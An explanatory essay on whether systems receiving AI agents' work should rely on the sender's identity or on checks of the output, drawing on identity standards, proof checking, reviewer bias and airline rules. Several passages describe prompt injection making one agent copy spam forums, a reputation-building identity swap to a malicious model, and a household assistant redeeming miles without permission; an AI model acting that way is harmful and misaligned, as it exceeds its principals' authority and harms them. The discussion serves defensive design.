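# Trusting AI agents by who they are or by what they produce

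## Identity, provenance and output quality: what each tells a downstream system

An AI agent is a software system, usually with a language model at its core, that takes actions or hands work to others with some independence. Agents increasingly act on work that other agents produced. For example, an agent might merge a patch that another wrote, or plan a week of deliveries around a forecast from an agent outside the company. The recipient must decide how much to rely on such work. Facts about who produced the work and tests of the work itself can both inform that decision, but people disagree about how much weight each deserves.

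Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent is about to order €40,000 worth of bearings. A credit-data firm's agent sends it a report on the supplier: 98% of deliveries arrived on time over the past two years, the accounts are in order, and the bearings are in stock. The purchasing agent can ask who sent the report. It can also check the figures, for example by comparing the delivery rate with the manufacturer's own delivery records or by looking up the supplier's filed accounts. Asking about the sender is usually quicker, but it only provides information about the sender, not about the bearings. Checking the figures tests the report's claims directly, but the purchasing agent can't check some of them, such as those on deliveries to other customers.

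The purchasing agent in this case is the *downstream system*, meaning whatever receives an agent's output and must decide whether to act on it. A downstream system can also be a program, an organisation or a person. The credit-data firm is the reporting agent's *operator*, the person or organisation that runs an agent and answers for it. An *output check* is any test of the work itself, such as running a program's tests, checking a proof, repeating a computation or having a reviewer read the text. Every practical check lets some bad work through, and its *false-pass rate* is the share of bad outputs it passes. A source's *track record* is its past results, which a downstream system can use to estimate the source's current reliability. *Trust calibration* means matching how much one relies on a source to how reliable it is for the task.

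The *provenance* of the report is the history of how it was produced, including the sender's identity and the agents, models, data and steps involved. Suppose the reporting agent took the 98% figure from a third agent, which had summarised the supplier's own brochure. The sender's identity is genuine, and only the provenance shows that the figure came from advertising. A standard called C2PA already supports such histories for images and other media. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes it as a signed record inside a file that declares which model made or altered the content, from what inputs and through which edits. The figure still needs checking even when its history is complete, because agents can honestly pass on and fully document a number that began as a typing error.

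### Four answers to "which agent is this?"

An AI agent can be identified at four levels. The *instance* is one copy running in a particular session. The *configuration* is the prompt (the standing instructions), tools and memory that turn a general model into a particular agent. The *model* is the underlying trained network. The *operator* is whoever runs the agent.

Two agents can match at one level and differ at another. For example, the purchasing agent might receive a second report on the same supplier from a rival data firm.

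| Level | Credit-data firm's agent | Rival firm's agent | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The credit-data firm | The rival firm | No |
| Model | A commercial model, version 4 | The same model, version 4 | Yes |
| Configuration | Instructions to work from filed accounts, with access to the company register | Instructions to summarise public statements, with web search only | No |
| Instance | A session that began at 9:02 | A session that began at 9:40 | No |

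A downstream system that identified agents by their model would treat the two reports the same way, even though only one of the agents opens the filed accounts.

Conversely, an agent's identity can stay the same while its model changes. Over a weekend, the credit-data firm moves its agent to a cheaper model and changes nothing else. Monday's agent has the same operator, name, prompt and tools as Friday's, but a different network does the work. In philosophy, *This Is So Claude!* (2026) observes that if an AI's boundaries are drawn around its scaffold (the software around the model), the same AI may survive a change of model while its character changes. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hostile version, in which someone registers a valid identifier for an agent, builds up a good reputation under it, and then secretly swaps in a malicious model.

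Instances matter because copies of an agent with the same model, operator and original set-up can come to behave differently. Otsuka et al. point out that one configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous copies. These copies do not all read the same things. If one opens a web page where an attacker has planted instructions (an attack known as prompt injection), it may start to misbehave while the others carry on as before.

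The four levels correspond closely to a classification in *AI Identity*, which separates the model, the configured agent, the running workload and delegated identity, a permission that traces back to a person or organisation with legal standing. Otsuka and colleagues add that delegated identity is not quite the same kind of category as the other three, because any of them can carry it. It overlaps only partly with the operator level, since the person an agent acts for may not be the firm that runs it.

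Identity schemes differ in what they identify. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) attaches an identifier to an instance, such as one chat session, whereas *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls for an identity that binds together the operator, the model or software version, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour.

The level chosen determines what a track record is evidence about. Three hundred accurate reports from before that weekend are evidence about the old model in that configuration. They carry over to the new model only to the extent that the configuration, rather than the old model, made them accurate. A model-level record combines reports from every firm that uses the model, including the brochure-reader. An instance-level record avoids this mixing, but the instance may disappear after a single report. The right level depends on the purpose. A manufacturer that wants compensation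 for a bad report needs to know the operator, while one that worries about planted instructions needs to know what happened to the particular instance.

### Three questions inside "can I trust it?"

People often use "can I trust this agent?" to ask three different things: whether it is who it claims to be, whether it may do what it is asking to do, and whether its work is good. Each needs different evidence. *Authentication* establishes who the agent is, typically with a cryptographic key or certificate. *Authorisation* determines what it may do, based on permissions from someone with the power to grant them. Only checking the output tests the quality of a particular piece of work, though a track record can help estimate it beforehand.

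A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. The credit-data firm's key may verify and its contract may entitle it to submit supplier reports, but the delivery rate may still be wrong because its agent misread a column. An impostor may pass on an accurate report copied from somewhere else. The genuine agent may have accurate figures but try to place the order itself, which nobody has allowed it to do.

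Authentication technology is further along than the rest, but its reach is limited. According to Otsuka and colleagues, current mechanisms authenticate the container of an identity (a token or certificate) but not its content (the model's weights, the prompt and the intent behind the next action). Part of the reason is that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential for an agent's identity cannot guarantee its behaviour. Authentication is also only as specific as the credential issued. According to figures they cite, 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. A shared key can show that a message came from the credit-data firm, but not which of the firm's agents wrote it.

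Official work on agent identity treats some of these questions separately. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contains separate lists of questions for industry on identification, authentication, authorisation, audit trails and prompt injection. None of the lists covers how to tell whether an agent's work is correct. The proposed project would also leave external agents from untrusted sources for later, so its first phase would not cover a purchasing agent that receives a report from an unknown agent.

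In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, announced a focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents. ITU (2026) explained that identity systems establish who is acting, while trustworthiness determines whether that actor is reliable. In the group's terms of reference, ITU calls identity alone "insufficient" and describes trust as something to evaluate continuously, based on behaviour, context, delegation and compliance with policy. This is only a plan of work so far, and the group scheduled its first meeting for November 2026 in Paris. Its task is to prepare for standards, and its planned outputs include common terms and reference designs.

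ITU's distinction is useful, but trustworthiness in ITU's sense is still a property of the actor, not of the work. A reliable firm sometimes sends out a bad report and an unreliable one sends out many good ones, so even knowing everything about the actor would not establish whether the figures in a particular report are right. ERC-8004, a protocol for agents that deal with strangers over the Ethereum blockchain, separates validation from identity and reputation. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes the protocol's registry for each, and the evidence for validation can include a repeat run of the task.

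### Vigilance and appropriate reliance

People faced the purchasing agent's choice long before software did. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) proposes that humans have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from others. It divides them into vigilance towards the source, which is about whom to believe, and vigilance towards the content, which is about what to believe.

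On their account, a reliable informant must be competent, meaning she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it. Both conditions vary with the topic, the audience and the circumstances. In their example, Joan's word on Japanese prints is generally good, but less so when she is selling one. Similarly, the credit-data firm may be excellent on accounts but poor on stock levels, and its report may be less trustworthy if the supplier paid for it. Tracking these differences takes effort, and Sperber and his co-authors note that people often rely on a general impression of trustworthiness instead.

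Sometimes the content alone settles whether to believe a claim. A logical proof is believable even from an untrustworthy source, and a contradiction is not believable from any source. Most claims are neither, so the hearer has to compare them with what she already believes. If a claim conflicts with her beliefs and she distrusts the source, she can reject it. If the source is authoritative and she was not sure of her own belief, she can revise the belief. The choice is harder when she is confident in both her belief and the source. Suppose the credit-data firm has never been wrong, but the manufacturer's records show 80% of deliveries on time rather than the firm's figure of 98%. Then either the records are unrepresentative or the firm has made a mistake, and the hearer has to judge the source as well as the content.

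Sperber and colleagues insist that vigilance is the opposite of *blind* trust, not of trust itself. They offered their account as a framework for research on people, and it combines assumptions from several fields without arguing for each in detail. Its vocabulary is useful for discussing AI agents, but it provides no evidence about how language models behave.

For decades, engineering psychologists have studied how vigilant people should be when using machines, mostly ones simpler than today's agents. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), reviewed research on why people rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and put the benefits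 at risk. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability, and reliance as a behaviour. They want designers to aim for appropriate reliance, which avoids both misuse and disuse of automation.

They use three properties to describe how well trust fits capability. Calibration is the match between the level of trust and what the system can do. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A purchasing agent that relied almost equally on a source that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time would have poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An agent whose trust had high specificity would rely on the credit-data firm for accounts but not for stock, and would reconsider on the Monday after the model changed.

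Lee and See also sort the information that supports trust into performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). For an agent, these correspond roughly to its track record, its configuration and its operator's aims. Trust based on only one of the three can be fragile, according to the studies of trust between people that Lee and See review.

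*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) defines an AI agent's reliance on other agents as calibrated if it picks the actions, such as delegating, checking or helping, that minimise total expected cost. This is a stricter requirement than having an accurate opinion of the source. Suppose the credit-data firm's reports are wrong one time in fifty. The purchasing agent may do best to accept the report for a €200 order, while a check may be worth its cost for the €40,000 order, even though the firm is equally reliable in both cases. If only one supplier makes the bearings and the manufacturer must buy them regardless, checking even a very doubtful report wastes money because the result cannot change the order.

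### The three positions

There are three positions on how a downstream system should weigh the source against the work. The first is to judge the output alone, so whether figures are fit to use depends only on whether they pass a good enough check, not on who sent them. The second is to give weight to identity, because checks miss errors and cost money, while an identified source has a track record and an operator who is accountable for it. The third is to combine the source's record with a check. The system uses the record and the stakes to decide how much to check the work, then adds each result to the record.

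## The case for judging outputs alone

People who think a downstream system should judge outputs alone accept that a sender's name is evidence, but they argue that a good enough check on the work makes the name redundant.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, explains why with a story. Arthur believes a surprising statement about rocks from a famous geologist but doubts an equally surprising one from a teenage delinquent. He is right to consider the speaker when he has nothing else to go on. Once he has heard both full technical cases, found them equally good, and confirmed the references, the geologist has a minor advantage at best. But if one speaker argues well about physics and another argues badly, Arthur should still believe the first far more after he learns that they have the same credentials.

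The asymmetry comes from what causes what. A true claim tends to have good arguments in its favour, and experts come to believe it because they see those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, and a person who has the arguments in hand no longer needs the sign. Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs only at night. Nightfall is a reason to expect a slippery pavement, but anyone who already knows that the sprinkler is on learns nothing more from the hour. In probability theory, the sprinkler *screens off* the night. (The section on combining a source's record with a check works through the calculation.)

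In the purchasing agent's case, the credit-data firm's reputation supports the 98% delivery figure because careful firms usually count correctly. If the agent had every delivery note and got 98% from its own count, the firm's reputation would give it no further reason to believe the figure.

The argument holds only if Arthur can follow the technical case and the case contains everything that bears on the claim. Yudkowsky concedes that neither condition is perfectly met in practice. A good authority is more likely to know about counterevidence, and hearing the evidence a lesser authority considered does not reveal what he missed. Some steps in an argument also rest on intuitions that take decades to acquire. Yudkowsky would therefore trust a statement about probability slightly more if it came from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on the subject, than if it came from himself. But stronger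 arguments easily outweigh that advantage, and Yudkowsky once found a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

Formal proofs come closest to meeting both conditions. A program can check every step, and no counterevidence can overturn a valid proof from accepted assumptions.

### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists built a system on this principle in the 1990s. An operating system sometimes needs to run a stranger's code in its kernel, the most privileged part, where a mistake can damage everything else. One safeguard is a cryptographic signature, which shows that a trusted person or compiler produced the code. Necula (1997) proposes an alternative in *Proof-Carrying Code* because he considers signatures weak. They depend on "personal authority", but trusted people sometimes make errors or even act maliciously, and the compilers they write are sometimes faulty or contain malicious code.

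1. The code's recipient publishes a safety policy. This lists the operations that foreign code may perform, the conditions that make each one safe, and what must be true when the code starts and finishes.
2. The producer compiles the code and derives a logical formula from it, called the verification condition. If the formula is provable, the code obeys the policy.
3. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof along with the code.
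4. The recipient derives the formula again from the code it received, and checks that the proof establishes that formula.
5. If the proof passes, the recipient runs the code as often as it likes, with no further safety checks during execution.

The producer does the hard part, finding the proof, and does it only once. The recipient has to trust only its own policy and checker. The core of the checker can be very small, and Necula estimates that a simple implementation of its rules takes a couple of pages of code.

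An attacker gains very little by tampering with the code. If someone alters it in transit, the recipient usually derives a different formula and the old proof fails. If the code and proof still match, the altered code obeys the policy and is safe to run. The recipient therefore needs neither cryptography nor an outside party to vouch for the sender. Necula and Lee had already pointed this out in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. They tried the method on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic an application wants. Necula reports that these filters, written in hand-tuned machine-level code, ran ten times faster than equivalents in a standard interpreted language, and that checking their proofs took negligible time.

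The guarantee covers only what the policy requires. Necula's main example is a function that adds the numbers in a list. The policy requires it to read only valid memory and return an integer, so a function that returned zero for every list would also pass. Necula also doubted that his way of producing proofs would scale to programs of realistic size, and he put more hope in compilers that would generate a proof while translating the code.

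### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

In 2026, AI systems solved famous mathematical problems faster than mathematicians could read the solutions. Some of these results passed a check, and mathematicians accepted them on that basis before anyone fully understood them.

The Jacobian conjecture is the simplest case. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length by addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map is reversible near a given point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere, the whole map is reversible. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Fable. He did so in a very casual social media post, which supplied the title of Monash Lens'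 *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The counterexample fits on three lines:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
  y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
  2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Checking it takes two steps. The first is to compute the determinant of this map, which routine algebra shows is −2 everywhere. The second is to confirm that the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A reader can do the second step by hand. At the second point, for example, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

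The mathematician Terence Tao remarked on how quick the check is. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) also explained that the map was hard to find because the determinant could have had more than a thousand non-constant terms, all of which had to cancel. He thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map.

The check does not depend on Alpöge, Anthropic or Fable, though Alpöge's job at a leading AI company may have helped the post get attention. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently verified the map with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

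Most theorems have no three-line certificate. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that VP ≠ VNP, which concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers by formulas that differ only in plus and minus signs. Computers can calculate the determinant efficiently, and Valiant conjectured that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof, and its rival OpenAI released another later that day. Each company also supplied a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs in which a small program called the kernel checks every step against basic rules of logic. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson judged in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the Lean versions certify the proofs well beyond the standard for a journal paper. *OpenAI a Anthropic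 předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (Root.cz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof also passed three independently written checkers.

Aaronson expects many people to reject the proofs anyway because they believe AI could not have solved such problems. He predicts that they will point to trivial flaws such as unused Lean code. Someone who rejects a checked proof because a machine wrote it relies on the source as much as someone who accepts an unchecked proof because a famous professor wrote it.

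Sometimes a machine check is the only check available. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, noted the next day that the proof had a Lean certificate although apparently no human had understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and many of its citations irrelevant. A referee who judged the paper by its writing might well have rejected it. Some of the other 371 results had no certificate, so mathematicians still had to read those papers.

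Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with Anthropic's Claude, is about 17 million lines of Lean code, too much for any person to read. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof a day after the announcement, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

Judging an output has to mean testing it, because its appearance can mislead. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Tao said that bad mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing badly, and that AI has "broken that signal". AI-written arguments look convincing whether or not they are right.

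A check also does little for people who neither run it nor trust whoever did. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen gave his first reaction to an OpenAI proof that built on his own work. He had yet to digest the proof but presumed it was correct because there was "supposedly" a Lean version, so at that point he was relying on a report that a check existed.

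### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker establishes that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but people still have to decide whether the statement expresses what they meant. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture from 2026, teaches that a proof can pass the checker and still establish the wrong theorem. This can happen when a theorem assumes a condition that nothing satisfies, as the slides from the VIASM (2026) course in Hanoi point out. For example, it is easy to prove that every supplier with more than 100% of its deliveries on time is solvent, because there are no such suppliers.

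A recent proof in quantum computing shows how much checking can be left to people even when software has verified the theorems. In November 2026 a start-up called Physical Superintelligence announced that an unreleased Anthropic model had helped it prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which implies that quantum computers have no exponential advantage on random data. Two independent implementations of the proof checker Lean accepted the four final theorems. But according to the start-up's own documentation, as described in Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), a human reader must still confirm that the Lean statement matches the published conjecture. No machine had checked the accompanying paper, and one theorem relied on a result by other researchers that nobody had put into Lean.

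Reading a formal statement is usually less work than reading a proof. The software company Succinct used Claude for formal verification and found that most of the human labour went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. A theorem may take a few lines to state, but Succinct warns in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that a full cryptographic protocol can mean auditing a thousand lines of Lean. The company still found this much easier than checking every argument in the paper being formalised by hand.

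If a trusted version of a statement already exists, a program can check whether a proof's statement matches it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a comparison program confirmed that the company's agents had proved the same statement that appears in Lean's public library. On Lean's public leaderboard, people carefully review each new problem before it joins the benchmark, and software then verifies the solutions automatically. Once people have agreed on what a problem means, they can accept a verified solution without relying on the reputation of whoever produced it.

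### Newcomers and famous names

Another argument for ignoring the source is that it is fairer to newcomers. Suppose a new credit-data firm produces more accurate reports than its established rival. If manufacturers accept reports only from firms with a track record, the newcomer can't get the business it needs to build one, and the manufacturers miss the better reports. Judging each report on its contents lets the newcomer compete.

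Academic publishing has a similar problem. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested whether an author's fame affects how reviewers treat a paper. They used a paper by two members of the team: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with more than 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, his former doctoral student, who had 42. Smith and Inoua submitted it to the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*. *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous* recounts that the team then emailed some 3,300 researchers to ask whether they would review it. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name at all.

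More of them agreed to review the paper when they saw Smith's name. The reviewers' recommendations also differed sharply.

| Author shown to the reviewer | Share recommending rejection |
|---|---|
| Smith only | 23% |
| No name | 48% |
| Inoua only | 65% |

Showing Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 25 percentage points compared with showing no name, and showing Inoua's raised it by 17. Reviewers saw the same paper in every case, and Smith and Inoua had written it together.

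Someone who favours using identity could reply that reviewers can't verify everything in a paper, so a strong record should count for something. But the reviewers had the work in front of them, and a gap of 42 points is hard to reconcile with the slight advantage that Yudkowsky allows an authority in that position. Huber and colleagues conclude that unbiased review requires, at a minimum, hiding authors' and reviewers' names from each other. Still, they tested only one paper in one field, and the gap in fame between its authors was unusually large. The reviewers were also people, so the result does not establish how language models treat a famous name.

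Optional anonymity may not be enough. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* examined 156,015 submissions to 57 physics journals whose publisher encouraged but did not require authors to remove their names. More prestigious first authors were less likely to remove theirs. If reviewers notice this, they could take a missing name as a sign that the author has little reputation. A downstream system meant to ignore sources would therefore do better to strip the names from everything it receives, as some researchers have done in debates between AI agents.

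### Work that has no complete check

The main objection to judging outputs alone is that most work, unlike mathematics, has no complete check. The purchasing agent can't see the supplier's deliveries to other customers. A program's tests cover only the situations that someone thought to test. A forecast can be well reasoned and still turn out wrong. Whenever some bad work can pass a check, the source's reliability is still evidence of how good the work that passed is.

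One of the first commenters on Yudkowsky's essay made much the same point about people. They said that only a few technical fields have full technical arguments presented to an audience able to assess them, and that even there the published arguments are often a small fraction of what convinced the author. Another commenter agreed, but replied that people who can partly evaluate an argument still tend to defer too much to authority and would do better to rely more on the argument.

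A commenter disputed that advice in 2024, arguing that popular cranks win debates because audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical arguments. A single flaw can invalidate an argument, and a partial evaluation may miss it. A downstream agent could likewise overestimate its ability to check a report. In that case, ignoring the sender would replace useful evidence with a poor judgement.

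One practical reply from those who favour judging outputs alone is to put more resources into checking. Mathematicians did this when human review fell short. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. After years of work, the referees could not certify the whole proof, so Hales turned to computer checking, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. AI is now making such checks quicker to produce. Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in a little under two weeks.

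Checkers have bugs too. In July, Lean's developers fixed one that had let false proofs through (Lean, 2026). The usual remedy is to add another check. Several groups have written their own versions of Lean's kernel, and Lean's developers point out that disagreements between these versions expose bugs that a single version would miss.

The other reply is to demand work in a form that the recipient can check. Necula noticed that a producer who struggles to prove a program safe can change the program, for example by making it check that an index falls within a list before using it. The added check makes the program do slightly more work but makes the proof easy. Similarly, the manufacturer could refuse any credit report that gives only a percentage, and insist on the underlying delivery records and a link to the filed accounts. An unknown firm could meet that demand as well as a famous one.

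These replies work well for code and calculations, where the recipient can rerun or prove the important steps, but less well for facts about the world. If the credit-data firm attaches signed delivery receipts from the supplier's other customers, the purchasing agent can check that the receipts add up to 98%, but it then has to ask who signed them and whether those customers exist. Unlike a proof, which the recipient can check using rules it already accepts, a delivery record requires trust in whoever supplied it. To avoid relying on anyone's word, the manufacturer would have to make its own observations, perhaps by placing a €500 trial order and timing the delivery. That would delay the main order, and one prompt delivery would be weak evidence about the next hundred.

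## The case for giving weight to identity

A €500 trial order can show whether a supplier delivers on time, but not whether the agent that placed it had permission to spend the money. The agent might have ordered the right bearings at a fair price even though the manufacturer had told its agents to buy nothing that month. Permission depends on who is asking and what they may ask for, so checking the work alone can't establish it. People who want downstream systems to give weight to identity start from cases like this. They also argue that a name gives injured parties someone to pursue when work turns out badly, and that operators who know this will take more care.

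### Correct but unauthorised actions

Biometric Update's *Indicio* recounts a hypothetical case that Michael Zureik, an adviser to the identity company Indicio, described in a webinar in November 2026. A traveller called Sarah gives her household's AI assistant the login to her frequent-flyer account so that it can watch fares. One night the assistant redeems 120,000 of her miles without her permission. Her husband Tom may have asked it about a flight, or someone may have hijacked the account.

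Suppose the airline inspects the booking as closely as it likes and finds that the login works, the account holds enough miles, the flight has a free seat and the price is right. At least four explanations fit what the airline sees.

| Who gave the order? | What the booking is | What the airline should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah | An ordinary purchase | Issue the ticket |
| Tom | Depends on whether Sarah lets him spend her miles | Ask Sarah |
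| Nobody (the assistant misunderstood its task) | A software error | Offer to cancel, then work out who bears the cost |
| An intruder | Theft | Cancel, return the miles and lock the account |

To tell permitted use from theft, the airline needs to know who gave the order and what Sarah allows, since she lent her login for watching fares, not for spending miles. A World Bank report that Biometric Update also describes recommends recording, for each grant of authority, whom the agent acts for, who granted the authority, which agent holds it, what the agent may do, how long the grant lasts, whether it is still in force and whether the agent can pass it on.

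Even the precautions that someone who prefers to judge outputs might suggest are checks on who placed the order. The airline can sensibly look for warning signs, such as a ticket in a stranger's name, or ask Sarah to confirm. The stranger's name is a warning only because it suggests that Sarah didn't place the order, and her confirmation is evidence about the order's source, not the quality of the booking.

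The authority argument applies only to actions that need someone's permission, such as spending miles, ordering bearings or deleting files. Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on permission, so the credit-data firm's delivery figure is no less accurate if its agent sent the report without approval.

Indicio's speakers argued that the usual ways of admitting agents leave Sarah's case unresolved. With a borrowed login, Sarah, Tom and an intruder all look the same to the airline. A separate key for each agent shows which agent acted, but not who told it to. Indicio sells a product that ties an agent to a credential from a government, bank or airline, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The credential may not solve the problem with Tom either, because a household assistant that mistook Tom's request for Sarah's could still present Sarah's credential.

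Mastercard and the travel-technology company Travelport have demonstrated a way to ask for consent to a particular purchase. Colhoun reports in *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings* that the traveller approved the itinerary and price, and Mastercard's software checked the transaction against that approval. This would protect Sarah's miles only if Tom and the intruder couldn't give the approval themselves.

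### United's ban and Delta's rule

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines banned AI agents from booking its flights without its permission. The airline warned that sharing account details with an AI assistant can expose private information and lead to unintended purchases, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. It also said that automated check-in could break federal rules, because passengers must declare that their bags contain no banned items. An agent could make this declaration accurately, but United reads the rules as requiring it to come from the passenger.

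Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* explains that United's website terms require written permission even for an AI agent whose every step a person approves. The terms also cover agents that only search the site, but customers may still plan trips with AI tools that stay off United's site and app. United says it will cancel prohibited bookings without notice, except those made before the ban, according to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*.

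United had no agreements with outside agents when it announced the policy, so the booking would have broken the rules even if Sarah had ordered the flight herself and watched her assistant book it. The rule applies whenever an unapproved agent is involved, whether Sarah or the intruder gave the order. The airline has not explained how it will detect agents that book through other companies, according to news.at's *United Airlines verbietet Buchungen durch KI-Agenten und droht mit Stornierung*.

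Security may not be the only motive for the ban. Travel Noire quotes United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, as saying "I don't want to create another middleman". The aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt told CBS News that flight searches cost airlines money and that United undoubtedly wants to avoid a surge of bot searches. The ban is therefore weak evidence about how much identity matters for safety, since an airline might want to exclude rival sellers even if it could identify them all.

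Delta Air Lines lets properly authenticated AI tools complete certain bookings, and makes customers responsible for authorising what the tools do for them. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said, "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is." Shaikh reports in *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents* that Bastian said Delta can recognise agents when they arrive and will allow only what it knows the customer wants. His example was checking in for a flight, which United gave as a reason for its ban.

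Delta's rule makes a known customer accountable, which helps when a booking goes wrong, but it doesn't by itself show whether Sarah, Tom or an intruder gave the order. Both airlines have seen relatively few agents so far, so neither approach has been tested much.

### Tracing harm to a particular agent

When a bad action isn't stopped in time, someone has to find out which agent took it and who should put it right. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, led two proposals that would make this easier.

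The first, *IDs for AI Systems*, describes an ID as a container with two parts. One is the instance's unique identifier, which could simply join a code for the system to a code for the session. The other part is a set of attributes, meaning any information that might help someone deal with the instance. Attributes fall into four broad categories:

- **Behaviour:** for example, past incidents.
- **Properties:** for example, test results or the system card, a document in which a developer describes its system.
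- **Context:** for example, the prompt or the contents of memory.
- **Relationships:** for example, which agent created this one and which agents it created in turn.

An aircraft's tail number works similarly, identifying one plane and linking to its maintenance history. The ID on a credit report could identify the 9:02 session, link to known problems with the system behind it and point to the agent that started it. Different recipients could see different attributes, so the human user's name, for example, might be available only to the authorities.

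*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) places IDs within a larger set of tools. *Identity binding* authenticates a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions, as number plates and registries link cars to drivers. The link doesn't have to be public. *Certification* lets an auditor or another party vouch for something about an agent, such as which tools it can use or whether a person reviews its actions. An ID can then carry both the certificates and the link to a legal person.

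Suppose a fraudster tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent starts a dozen sub-agents at several AI companies. Each sub-agent has an ID that names the company running it and the agent that created it. The phone company stores that ID with the record of each call. When victims complain, the police can trace the calls to the sub-agents, then to the original agent, and finally to the fraudster.

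*IDs for AI Systems*, the source of this example, claims only a modest benefit. Investigators could probably trace the calls through internet addresses anyway, so IDs might only save them time. The fraudster could also use a company that doesn't issue IDs, unless the phone company refuses to connect agents that lack one.

IDs might do more to stop a single harmful agent. Suppose one copy of a shopping agent reads a web page with planted instructions and begins to spam discussion forums. Each forum can cancel the access it gave that copy, but the copy can move on to another forum. If every forum sees the same ID for the copy, the company that runs the agent can trace their complaints to it, shut it down and leave the other copies working. If all the copies shared one key, a forum might have to block all of them to stop the faulty one.

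Certification would let a recipient learn something about an agent before dealing with it. In one version, a trusted third party searches the agent's history for planted instructions and, if it finds none, adds a certificate to the agent's ID. This gives the recipient evidence that may be missing from a finished report. But the third party has to read the agent's whole history, which may include its user's private business.

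A certificate is also only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. In a 2009 study they cite, websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Presumably the worst sites had the most to gain from a certificate that was easy to get. If agents were certified in the same way, a downstream system would be wrong to trust the certified ones more.

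Chan and colleagues also concede that someone who doesn't know how reliable a coding agent is may still be able to run software that verifies its code. Even then, that person may want an ID for the agent in case a fault turns up later.

### Names that are costly to discard

Besides helping people respond to bad work, identity may prevent some of it, because anyone who has to keep their name has a reason to protect their reputation. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by the economist Eric Friedman and the information scientist Paul Resnick, examines when this works among internet users.

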